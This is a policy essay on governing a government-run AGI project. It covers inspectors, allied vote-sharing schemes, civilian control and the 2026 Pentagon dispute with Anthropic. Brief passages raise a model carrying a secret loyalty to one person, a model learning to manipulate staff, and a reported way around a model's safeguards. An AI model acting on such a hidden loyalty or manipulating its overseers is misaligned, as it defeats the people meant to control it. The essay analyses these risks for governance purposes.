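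If the managers dismissed the report, the engineer could use a dissent channel and stay anonymous while someone else argued the case. Hastings-Woodhouse wants this channel to settle disputes as well as record them, and wants Congress to let a board of technical experts refuse new training runs. Szilard had nothing like this in 1945. But the managers, the advocate and the board would all work within the project, so the report would also need to go to inspectors and legislators.

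The inspectors could then test the model themselves. RUSI (2026), a British defense think tank, calls this third-party evaluation when the inspectors' organization is separate from the developer. Inspectors can question a closed model through a controlled interface without being able to copy it, but to study its inner workings they would have to enter the enclave, under the same rules as the staff. Every inspector would add some risk of theft, and RAND's experts disagreed about whether to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people. The government should at least vet inspectors itself, rather than rely on assurances from others as Groves did when Britain vouched for Fuchs, who was a Soviet spy.

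Several benefits of openness would remain. Congress could question the cost and the delays, and could withhold money for reasons it understood. People who did not work for the project's director would check the safety claims. Employees with doubts would have somewhere to raise them, and the public would know if something had gone wrong.

However, the public would be unable to tell whether the incident reports were complete. Senator Mondale learned of the Phillips review from a reporter's tip, but people with clearances on the project would risk prison for giving such a tip. Outside scientists would also be unable to repeat the tests, so a mistake shared by the project and its inspectors might go unnoticed.

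Legislators with clearances would also have trouble using what they knew. In 2003 officials briefed Senator Jay Rockefeller on a secret surveillance program. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he could not properly evaluate it because he was not allowed to consult his staff or outside experts. He kept a sealed copy of the letter. The program continued, and most Americans first heard of it from The New York Times in December 2005. An AGI project's overseers would need their own technical staff with clearances, and a right to say publicly that they objected, even if they could not say why.

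Secrecy would also hide how the government used the finished system. Voters could read that a model had passed its tests and cost $80 billion without learning that the president had ordered it to monitor political opponents. Inspectors could catch this only if they were allowed to read records of officials' requests to the model, and a mandate limited to safety testing might not cover those records.

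Publishing safety findings after a fixed delay could recover some of what the public would lose. If open models keep catching up within a year, most findings about a particular model will be of little use to a rival after that, so the law could require the project to publish them in full. The law would need exceptions for flaws that still had no fix and for methods that rivals had not yet discovered. Someone outside the project should decide on those exceptions, since its managers would be tempted to use them to hide their own mistakes.

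## Whether more member states would mean shared command

The Manhattan Project had foreign partners, and one of them, Britain, had a formal right to veto American use of the bomb. Britain never used the veto and lost it less than five years after obtaining it. Supporters of an international AGI project expect member states to share command of it, but Britain's experience shows that a formal right can give a partner little control.

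### Britain's right to refuse

By 1943 Britain had excellent atomic scientists but not enough steel or skilled workers to build even a pilot plant for bomb material. On 19 August Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Quebec to pool their efforts. According to Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), they promised never to use the bomb against each other, and to get each other's consent before using it against anyone else or sharing information about it with third parties. Churchill also let the president decide what commercial benefits Britain would get after the war.

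The Quebec Agreement created a Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian. The committee agreed on the program of work, allocated scarce materials and settled disputes about the agreement. It did not replace the American chain of command above Groves. Canada had a seat but no right to veto the bomb's use.

At the end of April 1945, Britain's representative on the committee warned London that the Americans would soon need an answer about using the bomb. Churchill approved a reply at the start of July. On 4 July the committee "took note" that both governments had agreed to its use against Japan, according to the US State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945). As Hymans (2009) points out in *Britain and Hiroshima*, this was blanket consent, covering Hiroshima, Nagasaki and any further Japanese target the Americans chose.

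Historians disagree about why Britain consented so easily. The official British historians thought that ministers considered their own opinion irrelevant and hoped to keep the partnership going after the war. Others argue that Churchill wanted the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet Union. Hymans puts more weight on Churchill's secrecy. Churchill refused to tell the full Cabinet or the military chiefs about the project, and wrote "What can they do about it?" on one request to tell more people. His three main advisers on the bomb all had doubts about how the Americans would use it. One of them, the ambassador Lord Halifax, went to Stimson on his own initiative to suggest giving Japan 48 hours' warning.

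Churchill's answer probably made no difference. In *Winston Churchill, the atomic bomb and the end of the war*, Ruane finds that the Americans had already chosen the first target without asking Britain, and that they requested its consent more as a courtesy than an obligation.

### How Congress ended the partnership

Because Roosevelt had made the Quebec Agreement without telling Congress, it was easy to undo. In November 1945 Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed a memorandum promising "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. Britain then asked for help in building plutonium reactors. According to Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, Truman replied that he had meant to share only basic science.

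In August 1946 the Atomic Energy Act largely settled the argument. Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) shows that Congress banned exchanges with other countries about industrial uses until it was satisfied that international safeguards worked. Anyone who disclosed restricted data to injure the United States could face the death penalty. The Act allowed for treaties approved by the Senate and later agreements approved by Congress, but the Quebec Agreement was neither.

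According to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, members of Congress learned of Britain's veto in 1947. Two leading senators pressed for its removal, and a new arrangement abolished it in January 1948. By then Britain's share of uranium ore was more useful to it than the veto. Since 1946 it had been receiving half of the new ore, more than it could use, while the American program was running short. The United States reopened negotiations largely to get that ore, and Britain received technical information in nine areas as part of the deal.

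Britain kept trying to recover a say over the bomb's use. In December 1950, during the Korean War, Truman told Prime Minister Clement Attlee that he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain, but he refused to put this in writing. Jessup kept a single copy of his record of the exchange (*Memorandum for the Record*, 1950), and American officials got the promise deleted from the British minutes that the two governments swapped. Jones (2011), in *Great Britain, the United States, and Consultation*, found that Britain sought a formal agreement on consultation until 1954, while the Americans insisted on deciding alone. Full cooperation resumed only in 1958, six years after Britain had tested its own bomb.

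An AGI partnership based on a promise between two leaders could end the same way. Approval by each country's legislature would take longer but would make the promise harder for a later president or a surprised Congress to discard.

### How Intelsat shared votes

Intelsat, the satellite organization that Bostrom prefers to CERN as a model, gave America's partners more durable rights. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded it in 1964 to own a worldwide communications system. COMSAT, a private company that the US government set up, managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat shows governments can share a technology with both commercial and strategic value.

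Each member's voting share depended on its expected use, estimated from telephone traffic. The founding quotas gave the United States 61 percent, Britain 8.4 percent, and France and West Germany 6.1 percent each. Countries that joined later could hold no more than 17 percent in total, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion. The American share therefore could not fall below 61 × 0.83, or about 50.6 percent, and nothing could pass without American support.

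Instead of a simple majority, 14 kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percent. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5 percent, so the United States also had to persuade at least one European government. On some matters, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days, so the Europeans could delay a decision but not stop it if those three countries sided with the United States. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

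The founders had agreed to renegotiate, and a permanent agreement took effect in 1973. It capped the American vote at 40 percent and began moving management away from COMSAT. The United Nations' text of the Intelsat agreement shows that it could take effect only after countries holding two-thirds of the quotas had joined, so the United States could have blocked its own loss of control. It had expected to lose influence eventually and had accepted this in exchange for a quick start on favorable terms. By 1973 it also had what it wanted most, a system that reached every continent.

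That bargain would be much riskier for America's partners in an AGI project. The early decisions about a superintelligence could matter more than all the later ones, and a country that controlled it might see no reason to honor a promise to renegotiate. Satellites also posed less of a military problem, because armed forces built separate systems for their secret communications.

### Two plans for an American-led coalition

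In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher Will MacAskill bases a detailed plan on Intelsat. The plan has nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and he chooses the other four for their importance to the chip industry. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, despite its chip factories, to make it easier for China to join later.

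The United States would own 52 percent of the project, and the other eight founders would share 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to all countries that followed the project's rules, whether or not they joined. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 percent, but only countries could vote. The project would hire one or more existing companies to build AGI, and its members would agree not to train frontier models elsewhere without permission.

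Most decisions would need a simple majority of shares. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The major decisions include choosing the company, setting the AI's basic rules, deploying a model and releasing its weights.

MacAskill calls his support for such a project tentative and expects many of his details to be wrong. He worries that it would be bureaucratic and unusual, and that it would concentrate power more than well-regulated companies would. Forethought's researchers had leaned against a single Western project for that last reason. In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill says he has become more hesitant since first writing the plan. He now thinks it more likely that AI will speed up its own development only modestly, and that companies will solve AI alignment for ordinary commercial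 reasons.

Haydn Belfield's allied partnership would give America's partners less say in decisions. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), he expects the US government to decide after notifying or consulting allies and companies. He compares the partnership mainly to the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin builds for the United States and for allies who share the cost. The partnership would start with one pilot model and expand if that went well. Eventually it might buy all the most advanced chips so that outsiders could no longer compete.

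| | MacAskill's project | Belfield's partnership |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the orders? | Usually the United States; a larger majority for major decisions | The US government, after consulting allies |
| Who pays? | Member states and other investors, in proportion to their shares | The United States, its allies and companies |
| Who is told? | A board of countries that each supply over 1 percent of the investment | Allies and companies, as far as their agreements require |
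| Who can refuse or stop the work? | The United States; enough other founders, on major decisions | The United States; an ally can only withdraw |
| Who answers for it afterwards? | Each government, to its own voters; nobody for the whole project | The US government, to Congress and the courts |

Belfield thinks allies would have some power, because they could bargain before joining and withdraw their money, researchers and chip supplies if they were unhappy. He ranks the partnership above private and purely national projects on safety and legitimacy, but last on feasibility. He also writes that allies had no say in decisions about the atomic bomb. That overlooks the Quebec Agreement's consent clause, though it fairly describes the clause's effect.

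### Which countries could pass or block a decision?

Suppose MacAskill's nine founders have to decide whether to deploy a model with ambiguous safety results. Nobody else has bought shares yet, and the eight smaller founders have split their 15 points equally, so each has 1.875. The United States holds 52 of the founders' 67 points, which gives it 78 percent of their votes. A group can block a decision if the other members cannot pass it on their own.

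| Rule | Smallest groups that can pass the decision | Smallest groups that can block it |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per state, simple majority | Any five states | Any five states |
| One vote per state, two-thirds | Any six states | Any four states |
| MacAskill's weights, simple majority | The United States alone | The United States alone |
| MacAskill's weights, two-thirds | The United States alone | The United States alone |
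| MacAskill's weights, two-thirds, plus two-thirds of founders | The United States and any five others | The United States alone, or any four others |

At this stage, a two-thirds vote would not restrain the United States. Only the requirement for six of the nine founders to agree would do so, and MacAskill's draft treaty leaves it out. This is probably an oversight, because he wants real limits on American power over the biggest decisions. But as written, the draft would allow the United States to deploy the model against the wishes of all eight partners.

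It also matters whether unsold shares count toward the total. If they do, a major decision needs 66.7 of 100 points, and the nine founders have only 67, so any founder with more than a third of a point could block it. Each partner would then have a veto, whereas none would if unsold shares were excluded. Intelsat avoided this problem by requiring a fixed percentage of votes in addition to the American ones.

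New members would not necessarily weaken the United States either. It would keep two-thirds of the votes unless other countries held more than 11 points, bringing the total above 78. If companies bought all the shares on sale, other countries might never hold that many. Even if the 10 points set aside for countries in good standing carried votes, the United States would have 52 of 77, slightly more than two-thirds.

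MacAskill's list of major decisions does not include starting or pausing a training run, so the United States could settle those questions alone unless the project's safety policy said otherwise. In Aschenbrenner's example of a three-month safety delay, four worried founders could hold back the model's release, but they could not stop the United States from training its successor in the meantime. The list does include enforcement of the project's agreements, which gives the United States a veto over any action against itself.

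### What the votes leave out

In this example the Netherlands would have more influence than New Zealand, despite having an equal vote. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that advanced chip factories cannot currently replace, so a Dutch threat to leave would worry Washington far more than one from New Zealand. Britain's uranium gave it the same kind of leverage in 1947. Such threats work best early on, because chips already in use would keep running even if their supplier objected.

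Dependence on the United States would also make its partners less able to oppose it. Belfield notes that America's East Asian allies rely on it for their defense against China. A Japanese or South Korean government would hesitate to vote against Washington on the matter Washington cared about most. Four founders could block a major decision under MacAskill's full rules, but all eight possible objectors are American allies, and the United States could pressure or reward them one at a time.

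Partners would also need enough information to use their votes. Most British ministers could not have questioned the consent Britain gave in 1945 because they did not know there was a bomb. In an AGI project, each member would need its own experts with access to the test results and permission to brief more than one minister. Otherwise, most members would have to base their votes on what the United States chose to tell them.

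### Could the host state take the project?

The host state would control the land, guards and electricity supply, however the treaty divided the votes. MacAskill would put half of the project's computers in the United States, because electricity is generally cheaper there and because this would make the plan more attractive to Washington. Belfield would put the computing clusters in the United States and have American security agencies protect them. If a US president ordered troops into the data centers, a unanimous vote by the other members would not remove them. CERN has had little reason to worry about this, since France would gain very little by seizing a particle collider.

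Spreading the computers across several countries would only partly help. MacAskill wants the project to fund training runs perhaps 3 to 10 times as large as would otherwise happen. If computing power grew to match and half of it were in the United States, that half would support runs 1.5 to 5 times as large. The United States could then seize only the computers on its own soil and still end up stronger than if it had never joined.

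Training is also less efficient when the computers are far apart. Belfield cites an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train this way. He adds that several sites are harder than one to secure and to monitor for secret training runs. Every country with a data center would become a host state and could seize the part of the project on its territory.

MacAskill's second remedy is to give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches for the data centers. This could deter a seizure, but any one of nine governments could then shut down the project, or threaten to do so during an unrelated dispute. A hacker would need to break into only one government's systems. American guards might also be able to disconnect the switches before anyone abroad noticed. MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept this, and he mentions a milder version in which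 each founding country owns some of the chips and can destroy only those. The United States would find that easier to accept, but it would still have its own chips if the other countries destroyed theirs.

A third remedy would protect the model weights instead of the buildings. The project would encrypt them and divide the key among the founders, so that no country could unlock them alone. In one method, Shamir's secret sharing, each founder holds a point on a hidden curve. Any six points are enough to work out the curve and recover the key, but five reveal nothing about it. This would protect a stored model very well but a running model much less, because the chips must use the decrypted weights, and a government with physical control of the machines would have a good chance of copying them.

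Belfield describes another safeguard, chips that would start a training run only after every party had approved it with a digital signature. A host that seized these chips could not easily use them for a new run. But engineers would have to develop the chips before the project bought its computers, and the host would have years to look for a way around the signature requirement.

These measures would work better together than separately. They could make a seizure slower and more visible, giving the other members time to cut off supplies or withdraw their staff, but they could not make a determined host obey a vote. If the host is also the strongest military power and the largest shareholder, its partners would probably be able to influence its decisions but not reverse them.

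### Would several governments answer to anyone?

When several governments share a decision, each can leave the hard part to the others. In March 1945 Churchill's adviser Lord Cherwell assured him that the Americans understood the dangers of an atomic arms race and would surely propose something before using the bomb, but they did not. After the war Churchill told Parliament that he and Truman had made the decision to use the bomb together, although he had only approved American plans. Attlee was prime minister when the bombs fell, and by his own account had known "absolutely nothing" about the weapon before taking office. The British Academy's *The Nuclear Certificate* found that no Cabinet or Cabinet committee had taken part in any nuclear decision before Attlee's government.

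A nine-member AGI project would give governments more opportunities to shift blame. After an accident, a Canadian minister could blame the American majority, and an American official could point out that Canada had voted for deployment. If the votes were secret, neither country's voters could check these claims. The members could reduce this problem by publishing each government's vote, after a delay if necessary, and by letting a committee in each parliament question its country's representative.

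With those rules, more members could improve accountability. Officials would have to justify the project's cost to nine legislatures, any of which might expose a concealed safety problem. Belfield expects public debate in several countries to make a secret and reckless decision less likely. Unlike Churchill and Roosevelt, the members' leaders could hardly hide a program costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

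People in most other countries would still have no representative to question. The nine founders have roughly 9 percent of the world's population, and MacAskill concedes that his plan is unrepresentative and unjust to most people. He would divide half of the reserved 10 percent equally among countries and the other half by population. India, with more than a sixth of the world's people, would get about 0.9 percent of the project.

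### Leaving China out

Both plans exclude China from the founding group, and Belfield rules it out altogether because of the risk of espionage. MacAskill would invite China to join later or, if it preferred, to stay outside and stop training frontier models. In return it would get some access to the project's AI, a share of the profits, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. If it refused, the members would cut it off from AI-related trade.

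The offer would be weakest on sovereignty, which is probably what China cares about most. Its leaders would have to trust a promise about sovereignty from countries about to possess superintelligence, when even Britain could not hold the United States to its promise about the bomb. The threat to cut off trade may not frighten them much either, because Chinese companies have models only about three months behind the best ones on sale. China might keep training its own models.

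A close Chinese rival would take away much of the project's purpose. MacAskill wants a monopoly on AGI so that its developers can slow down when a model looks dangerous, which they could not safely do with a rival close behind. Military command would make a race worse, but even without it, a coalition that combined the chips and researchers of nine countries could alarm China more than an American company does.

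Belfield argues that a joint project would be less threatening because the United States would find it hard to secretly recruit allies for a surprise attack. This is a good argument for a project in which the allies must approve any use of the AI. It does not fit his own plan very well, because the United States would make the decisions and guard the computers, so it would not need to recruit anyone.

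His other suggestion is more promising. The partners would have to tell each other when a large training run would start, how much computing power it would use and how the model had performed in safety tests. They could give China an edited version of this information, and perhaps allow inspections, without handing over weights or methods. China would still have no vote, but it would have some evidence of what the project was doing and could offer similar evidence about its own work in return.

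## Whether civilian control would change who can give orders

Foreign partners might limit a president who controls an AGI. Supporters of the Apollo model hope that civilian control would too, and that it would protect people at home as well as abroad. But "civilian control" can mean three different arrangements, which restrain a president to very different degrees.

Civilian staff or leadership would not restrain a president much, because presidents are civilians too and can usually replace a civilian administrator who disobeys. Los Alamos had civilian staff under General Groves's command, while at NASA General Phillips worked for civilian managers. The Manhattan Project was also under civilian control at the top, since Groves answered to Stimson and Roosevelt. Only legal limits on what anyone in the government may order, including the president, would restrain a president much, and they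 still need someone to enforce them, such as a court, a legislature or an employee who refuses an unlawful order.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

After the war the United States combined all three arrangements. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which took over the Manhattan Project's laboratories, factories and bombs on 1 January 1947. The president chose the five civilians who ran it, and the Senate confirmed them. The armed forces could advise the AEC and complain about its decisions, but they no longer commanded the work.

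Congress also gave itself far more access than Representative Engel had during the war. Nine senators and nine representatives sat on a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, and the AEC had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed".

The president still controlled the bomb under the Act. He decided each year how many weapons the AEC would make, and he could order it to hand them to the armed forces. Civilians kept physical custody of the bombs at first, and Truman refused a military request for custody in 1948. But he transferred nine bomb cores to the Air Force in 1951, during the Korean War, and by the early 1960s the armed forces held most of the stockpile.

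The decision to build the hydrogen bomb showed that the commissioners could do little if the president disagreed. In October 1949 the AEC's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed a crash program to build it. The commissioners then voted three to two against the program. Truman ordered the work to go ahead in January 1950. The Joint Committee did not restrain him, and its chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, had urged him to build the weapon. The American stockpile grew from about a dozen bombs in 1947 to more than 18,000 in 1960.

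Civilian leaders did not always tolerate dissent either. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission voted four to one to deny Oppenheimer a security clearance. Its general manager, Kenneth Nichols, formerly Groves's deputy, had drawn up the charges, which included Oppenheimer's opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

The AEC was also a poor judge of its own work. From 1954 it had to both promote nuclear power and regulate it. In 1956 its safety advisers reported that they lacked the evidence to say a proposed reactor near Detroit would be safe at that site. The AEC approved construction anyway and resisted releasing the report. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt. In 1974 Congress split the AEC, giving regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and development and weapons work to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. An AGI project would have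 the same conflict of interest if the officials who built a model also certified its safety.

### When an order needs fewer people

Presidents have needed many people to carry out their orders, and some of those people have refused. In 1972 the White House counsel, John Dean, gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the Internal Revenue Service, a list of President Richard Nixon's opponents to investigate. Walters took the list to the Treasury secretary, who told him to do nothing, and Walters locked it in a safe.

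Refusal can also work inside a secret program. In March 2004, senior Justice Department officials would not certify part of the surveillance program that had troubled Senator Rockefeller. President George W. Bush renewed the program without their certification, but agreed to change it when they and the FBI director prepared to resign.

This check has often failed. FBI agents spied on and harassed civil rights and antiwar groups for 15 years under COINTELPRO, a program that became public only after activists stole files from an FBI office in 1971. Still, large operations against a population have needed large staffs. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 employees in 1989, in a country of 16 million people.

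An AGI could do most of that work. It could read messages, write reports on thousands of people and suggest how to pressure each one, and a few people with access could start it. Suppose an order requires the help of *n* people, each has a 5 percent chance of refusing, and one refusal stops it. The chance that everyone complies is 0.95ⁿ, which is 0.6 percent for 100 people and 77 percent for five. Real employees influence one another, and a president can replace those who refuse, so the exact figures mean little. But each job that AI takes over removes a person who might have refused the order or told a reporter about it.

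A model might refuse illegal orders. Developers already train models to decline some requests, and a model would have no salary or pension to lose, so in that respect it could be a better check than an official afraid of losing theirs. But copies of the same model tend to behave alike, so whoever chose its training would be choosing which orders the whole workforce would refuse. In a government project, that person would probably work for the president. Forethought's worry about secret loyalties also applies, because a model could refuse illegal orders from everyone except the person it was loyal to.

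### Safeguards for a centralized project

Hastings-Woodhouse would give an AGI project's employees more power than Apollo's had. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run through one designated contact, much as a Toyota worker can stop the production line. A longer pause would need approval from increasingly senior people. The contact would avoid the model while on duty, in case the model had learned to manipulate people. The president could also order a halt.

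The main check would be a civilian-led board of experts that could refuse new training runs. A supermajority of its members would also have to approve the move to later stages, the staff's use of the finished model, and any access to new data or computer systems. At each point the technical team would have to show that going ahead was safe. If it could not, the project would stop, even if nobody had shown that the model was dangerous.

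Hastings-Woodhouse takes the board's design partly from two nuclear agencies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can make binding rules for power plants. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board inspects weapons sites, and the Department of Energy must answer its recommendations but can reject them. The safety board's five members must have proven expertise and be confirmed by the Senate, and no more than three can belong to one party. A special inspector general, like the one Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan, could investigate whether the AGI project followed its own rules.

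These measures would probably work well against a careless director in a hurry, but they would do much less to stop a president from misusing a model that had passed every safety test. Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the board to technical safety as far as possible, to keep it from becoming too powerful itself, and would leave strategic uses to other officials. The proposal includes an office to prepare for crises such as an internal power grab, but otherwise leaves the concentration of power for others to address.

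The board's control over access to data comes closest to filling this gap. A president who wanted to use the model to search opponents' tax records would have to connect it to those records, and the board could refuse. But if the board could consider only technical safety, it would have to argue that the connection was unsafe, even when its objection was that the search was illegal. Congress should let the board, or preferably a court, refuse unlawful uses directly.

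Since 1998, tax law has made it a crime for the president or White House staff to ask for an audit of a particular person, and tax officials who receive such a request must report it to an inspector general. A similar law for AGI could ban requests to target political opponents and require anyone who received one to report it. Automation would help with enforcement because automated systems could log every request in full. If Congress or a court held a copy of the log, its staff could look for abuses without relying on anyone in the project to report them.

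All this depends on officials whom a president cannot easily remove. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025 and a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that June. A judge later found that the inspectors general had been dismissed illegally but did not reinstate them. Criminal penalties are also a limited check, because a president can pardon subordinates for federal crimes, and in 2024 the Supreme Court gave former presidents at least presumptive immunity from prosecution for their official acts.

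The safeguards would therefore hold best if the people responsible for them did not all owe their jobs to the president. A president could still defy the safeguards, but a court and a congressional committee would see it happen.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had supplied its Claude models for classified work on condition that nobody used them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted companies to accept "any lawful use", according to TechInformed's *Pentagon labels Anthropic a supply chain risk after safeguards dispute*, and in early 2026 Anthropic refused.

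On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, until that Friday evening to allow the military unrestricted access to the company's model, Claude. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that Hegseth threatened to either cut ties and declare the company a "supply chain risk", or use the Defense Production Act to make it adapt Claude to the military's needs, if Amodei refused. These threats are hard to reconcile, because they imply that Claude is both too risky for the military to use and too valuable for it to do without.

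Amodei refused, and Hegseth chose the first option. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company and allowed six months for another supplier to take over, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026).

Hegseth announced the order to contractors on social media. Almost four weeks later, a government lawyer conceded in court that the post had no legal effect, as S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon* reported. In the meantime, contractors who read the post could easily have taken it for a binding order. A president or secretary can get many people to obey an instruction before a judge decides whether it was lawful.

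Hegseth had designated the company under two laws, and the courts have ruled differently on the two designations. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that one was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

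The appeals judges thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security work the department considered authorized. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*), arguing that the ruling leaves companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

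The Pentagon has a serious argument. Amodei could refuse only because unelected company heads have the power that troubles Gibbons, and the appeals court worried that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation. But an "any lawful use" standard restricts the government no more than the law already does. American agencies have bought people's location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and an AGI could combine such data into a detailed record of someone's life.

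Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Its refusal kept Claude from unrestricted military use, but the Pentagon could still buy a different model on the terms it wanted. A government AGI project would have no separate company that could refuse. Hegseth would not have needed a blacklist or the Defense Production Act, because the people who set the model's limits would already have worked for the government.

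### Who decides on a release

The dispute is part of what some analysts call soft nationalization, in which the state gains more control over private AI companies without owning them. The Cairo Review predicts that this will happen in stages. The government first learns more about what the companies are doing, then puts conditions on training and release, and then brings some of the work into secure facilities. It would take over a company outright only if those steps failed or a crisis occurred. A dangerous new capability, a Chinese breakthrough or the military's growing dependence on the models could speed this up.

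President Joe Biden took the first step in 2023, when he used the Defense Production Act to make developers report safety tests and large computing clusters. Trump's June 2026 order on early government access is formally weaker because it is voluntary. A few weeks earlier, he had backed away from a reportedly stronger order, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Yet The Cairo Review reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects early access to their models whatever the order says. Companies can find an unwritten expectation harder to resist than a regulation because they have no text to challenge in court.

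The temporary restriction on Claude Fable 5 went further, because Anthropic had already judged the model ready for release. Amazon's cloud business reportedly alerted officials to a possible way around the model's safeguards. Amazon hosts other companies' models and also makes its own, so it has an interest in what happens to a competitor. According to the Cairo Review, several agencies were probably involved, likely including the National Security Agency. If so, civilian and military officials jointly held the model back, and neither voters nor Congress could tell who was responsible.

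On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it. According to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. A week earlier, leading AI companies had signed a voluntary agreement to police themselves.

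The Force has civilian leadership but few visible legal limits. Trump said its task is to make sure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and to protect Americans' interests, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). The announcement did not mention a role for Congress. The Senate must confirm Clayton as intelligence director but has no say over a White House chief of staff. Congress designed the Federal Trade Commission to work at some distance from the president, yet its chairman now sits on a body that reports to him. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in the group, had insisted that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk after a judge ruled otherwise, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

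So far the Force coordinates agencies and talks to companies, but it does not command an AGI project. If the president started one, the Force's officials would be the obvious people to run it, and they already report to him.

### A ban, a public stake or a national laboratory

Some politicians and writers want much more public control than this. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligence, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The president can normally fire the head of a cabinet department, so the new department would not be independent. But if the department enforced the ban, the president would have no superintelligence to misuse, which is better protection than any rule about who commands one. For that to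 work, the ban would have to cover secret government programs as strictly as companies.

Sanders's June bill would put half of each major AI company's shares in a publicly owned fund, which would pay dividends and give the public votes and seats on the companies' boards. Three days after Sanders announced it, Trump said the government might take stakes in AI companies. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected that nationalization would speed up a fusion of corporations and government. Sacks has a point if the president chooses who casts the public's votes. With half of Anthropic's votes, Hegseth's side might have settled the February dispute in a board meeting. A president would have much less control if citizens voted directly, or if Congress and the states appointed a board to cast the votes.

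Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders propose public ownership of OpenAI and Anthropic only if the companies fail financially (*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, 2026). They would turn the companies' research and product teams into something like national laboratories under congressional oversight. Local or regional bodies would own the data centers, as many towns own their water or electricity supply. The laboratories would make useful, open AI for the public and give up the goal of replacing people with AGI.

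These laboratories could be called democratically controlled and still take orders from the president. Los Alamos, a national laboratory, designs weapons for the president. Congress can question such laboratories and cut their budgets, but the energy secretary oversees them. Schneier and Sanders's plan for the data centers may be the better safeguard. If cities and regions owned the computers, a president would need the cooperation of managers outside the federal government to run a model on a large scale. This safeguard would be weak if the model could also run on the Pentagon's own chips.

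The plan may also never be tried. Anthropic's yearly revenue was approaching $47 billion in May, according to Lichtenberg, although OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion in 2026.

### One order through four models

Suppose a president orders an AGI project to run its best model on the messages, bank records and movements of opposition politicians, and use the results to ruin them. The order would be illegal in the United States. Suppose also that AI has replaced most of the project's staff, but the project otherwise keeps the rules of whichever institution it copies.

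| Model and step | Who must act? | Who learns of it? | Who can lawfully refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan: passing on the order | The defense secretary and the general in charge | A few senior officials | Both of them |
| Manhattan: running the model | A few operators with clearances | The operators, who may know only their own task | The operators, if they realize what the task is for |
| Apollo: passing on the order | The civilian administrator | The agency's senior managers and lawyers | The administrator and managers |
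| Apollo: running the model | Agency engineers and contractors | The safety office, and perhaps Congress | The engineers and contractors |
| CERN: passing on the order | The Director-General | The Council, if the Director-General reports it | The Director-General and the Council |
| CERN: running the model | The laboratory's staff or, after a seizure, the host state's troops and engineers | Other member states, quickly if there is a seizure | The staff; the troops, if the seizure is illegal |
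| DARPA: passing on the order | The defense secretary, the director and a program manager | Those officials and the outside team | All of them |
| DARPA: running the model | The outside team or, after the handover, military operators | The team before the handover; only the operators and their commanders after it | The team or the operators |

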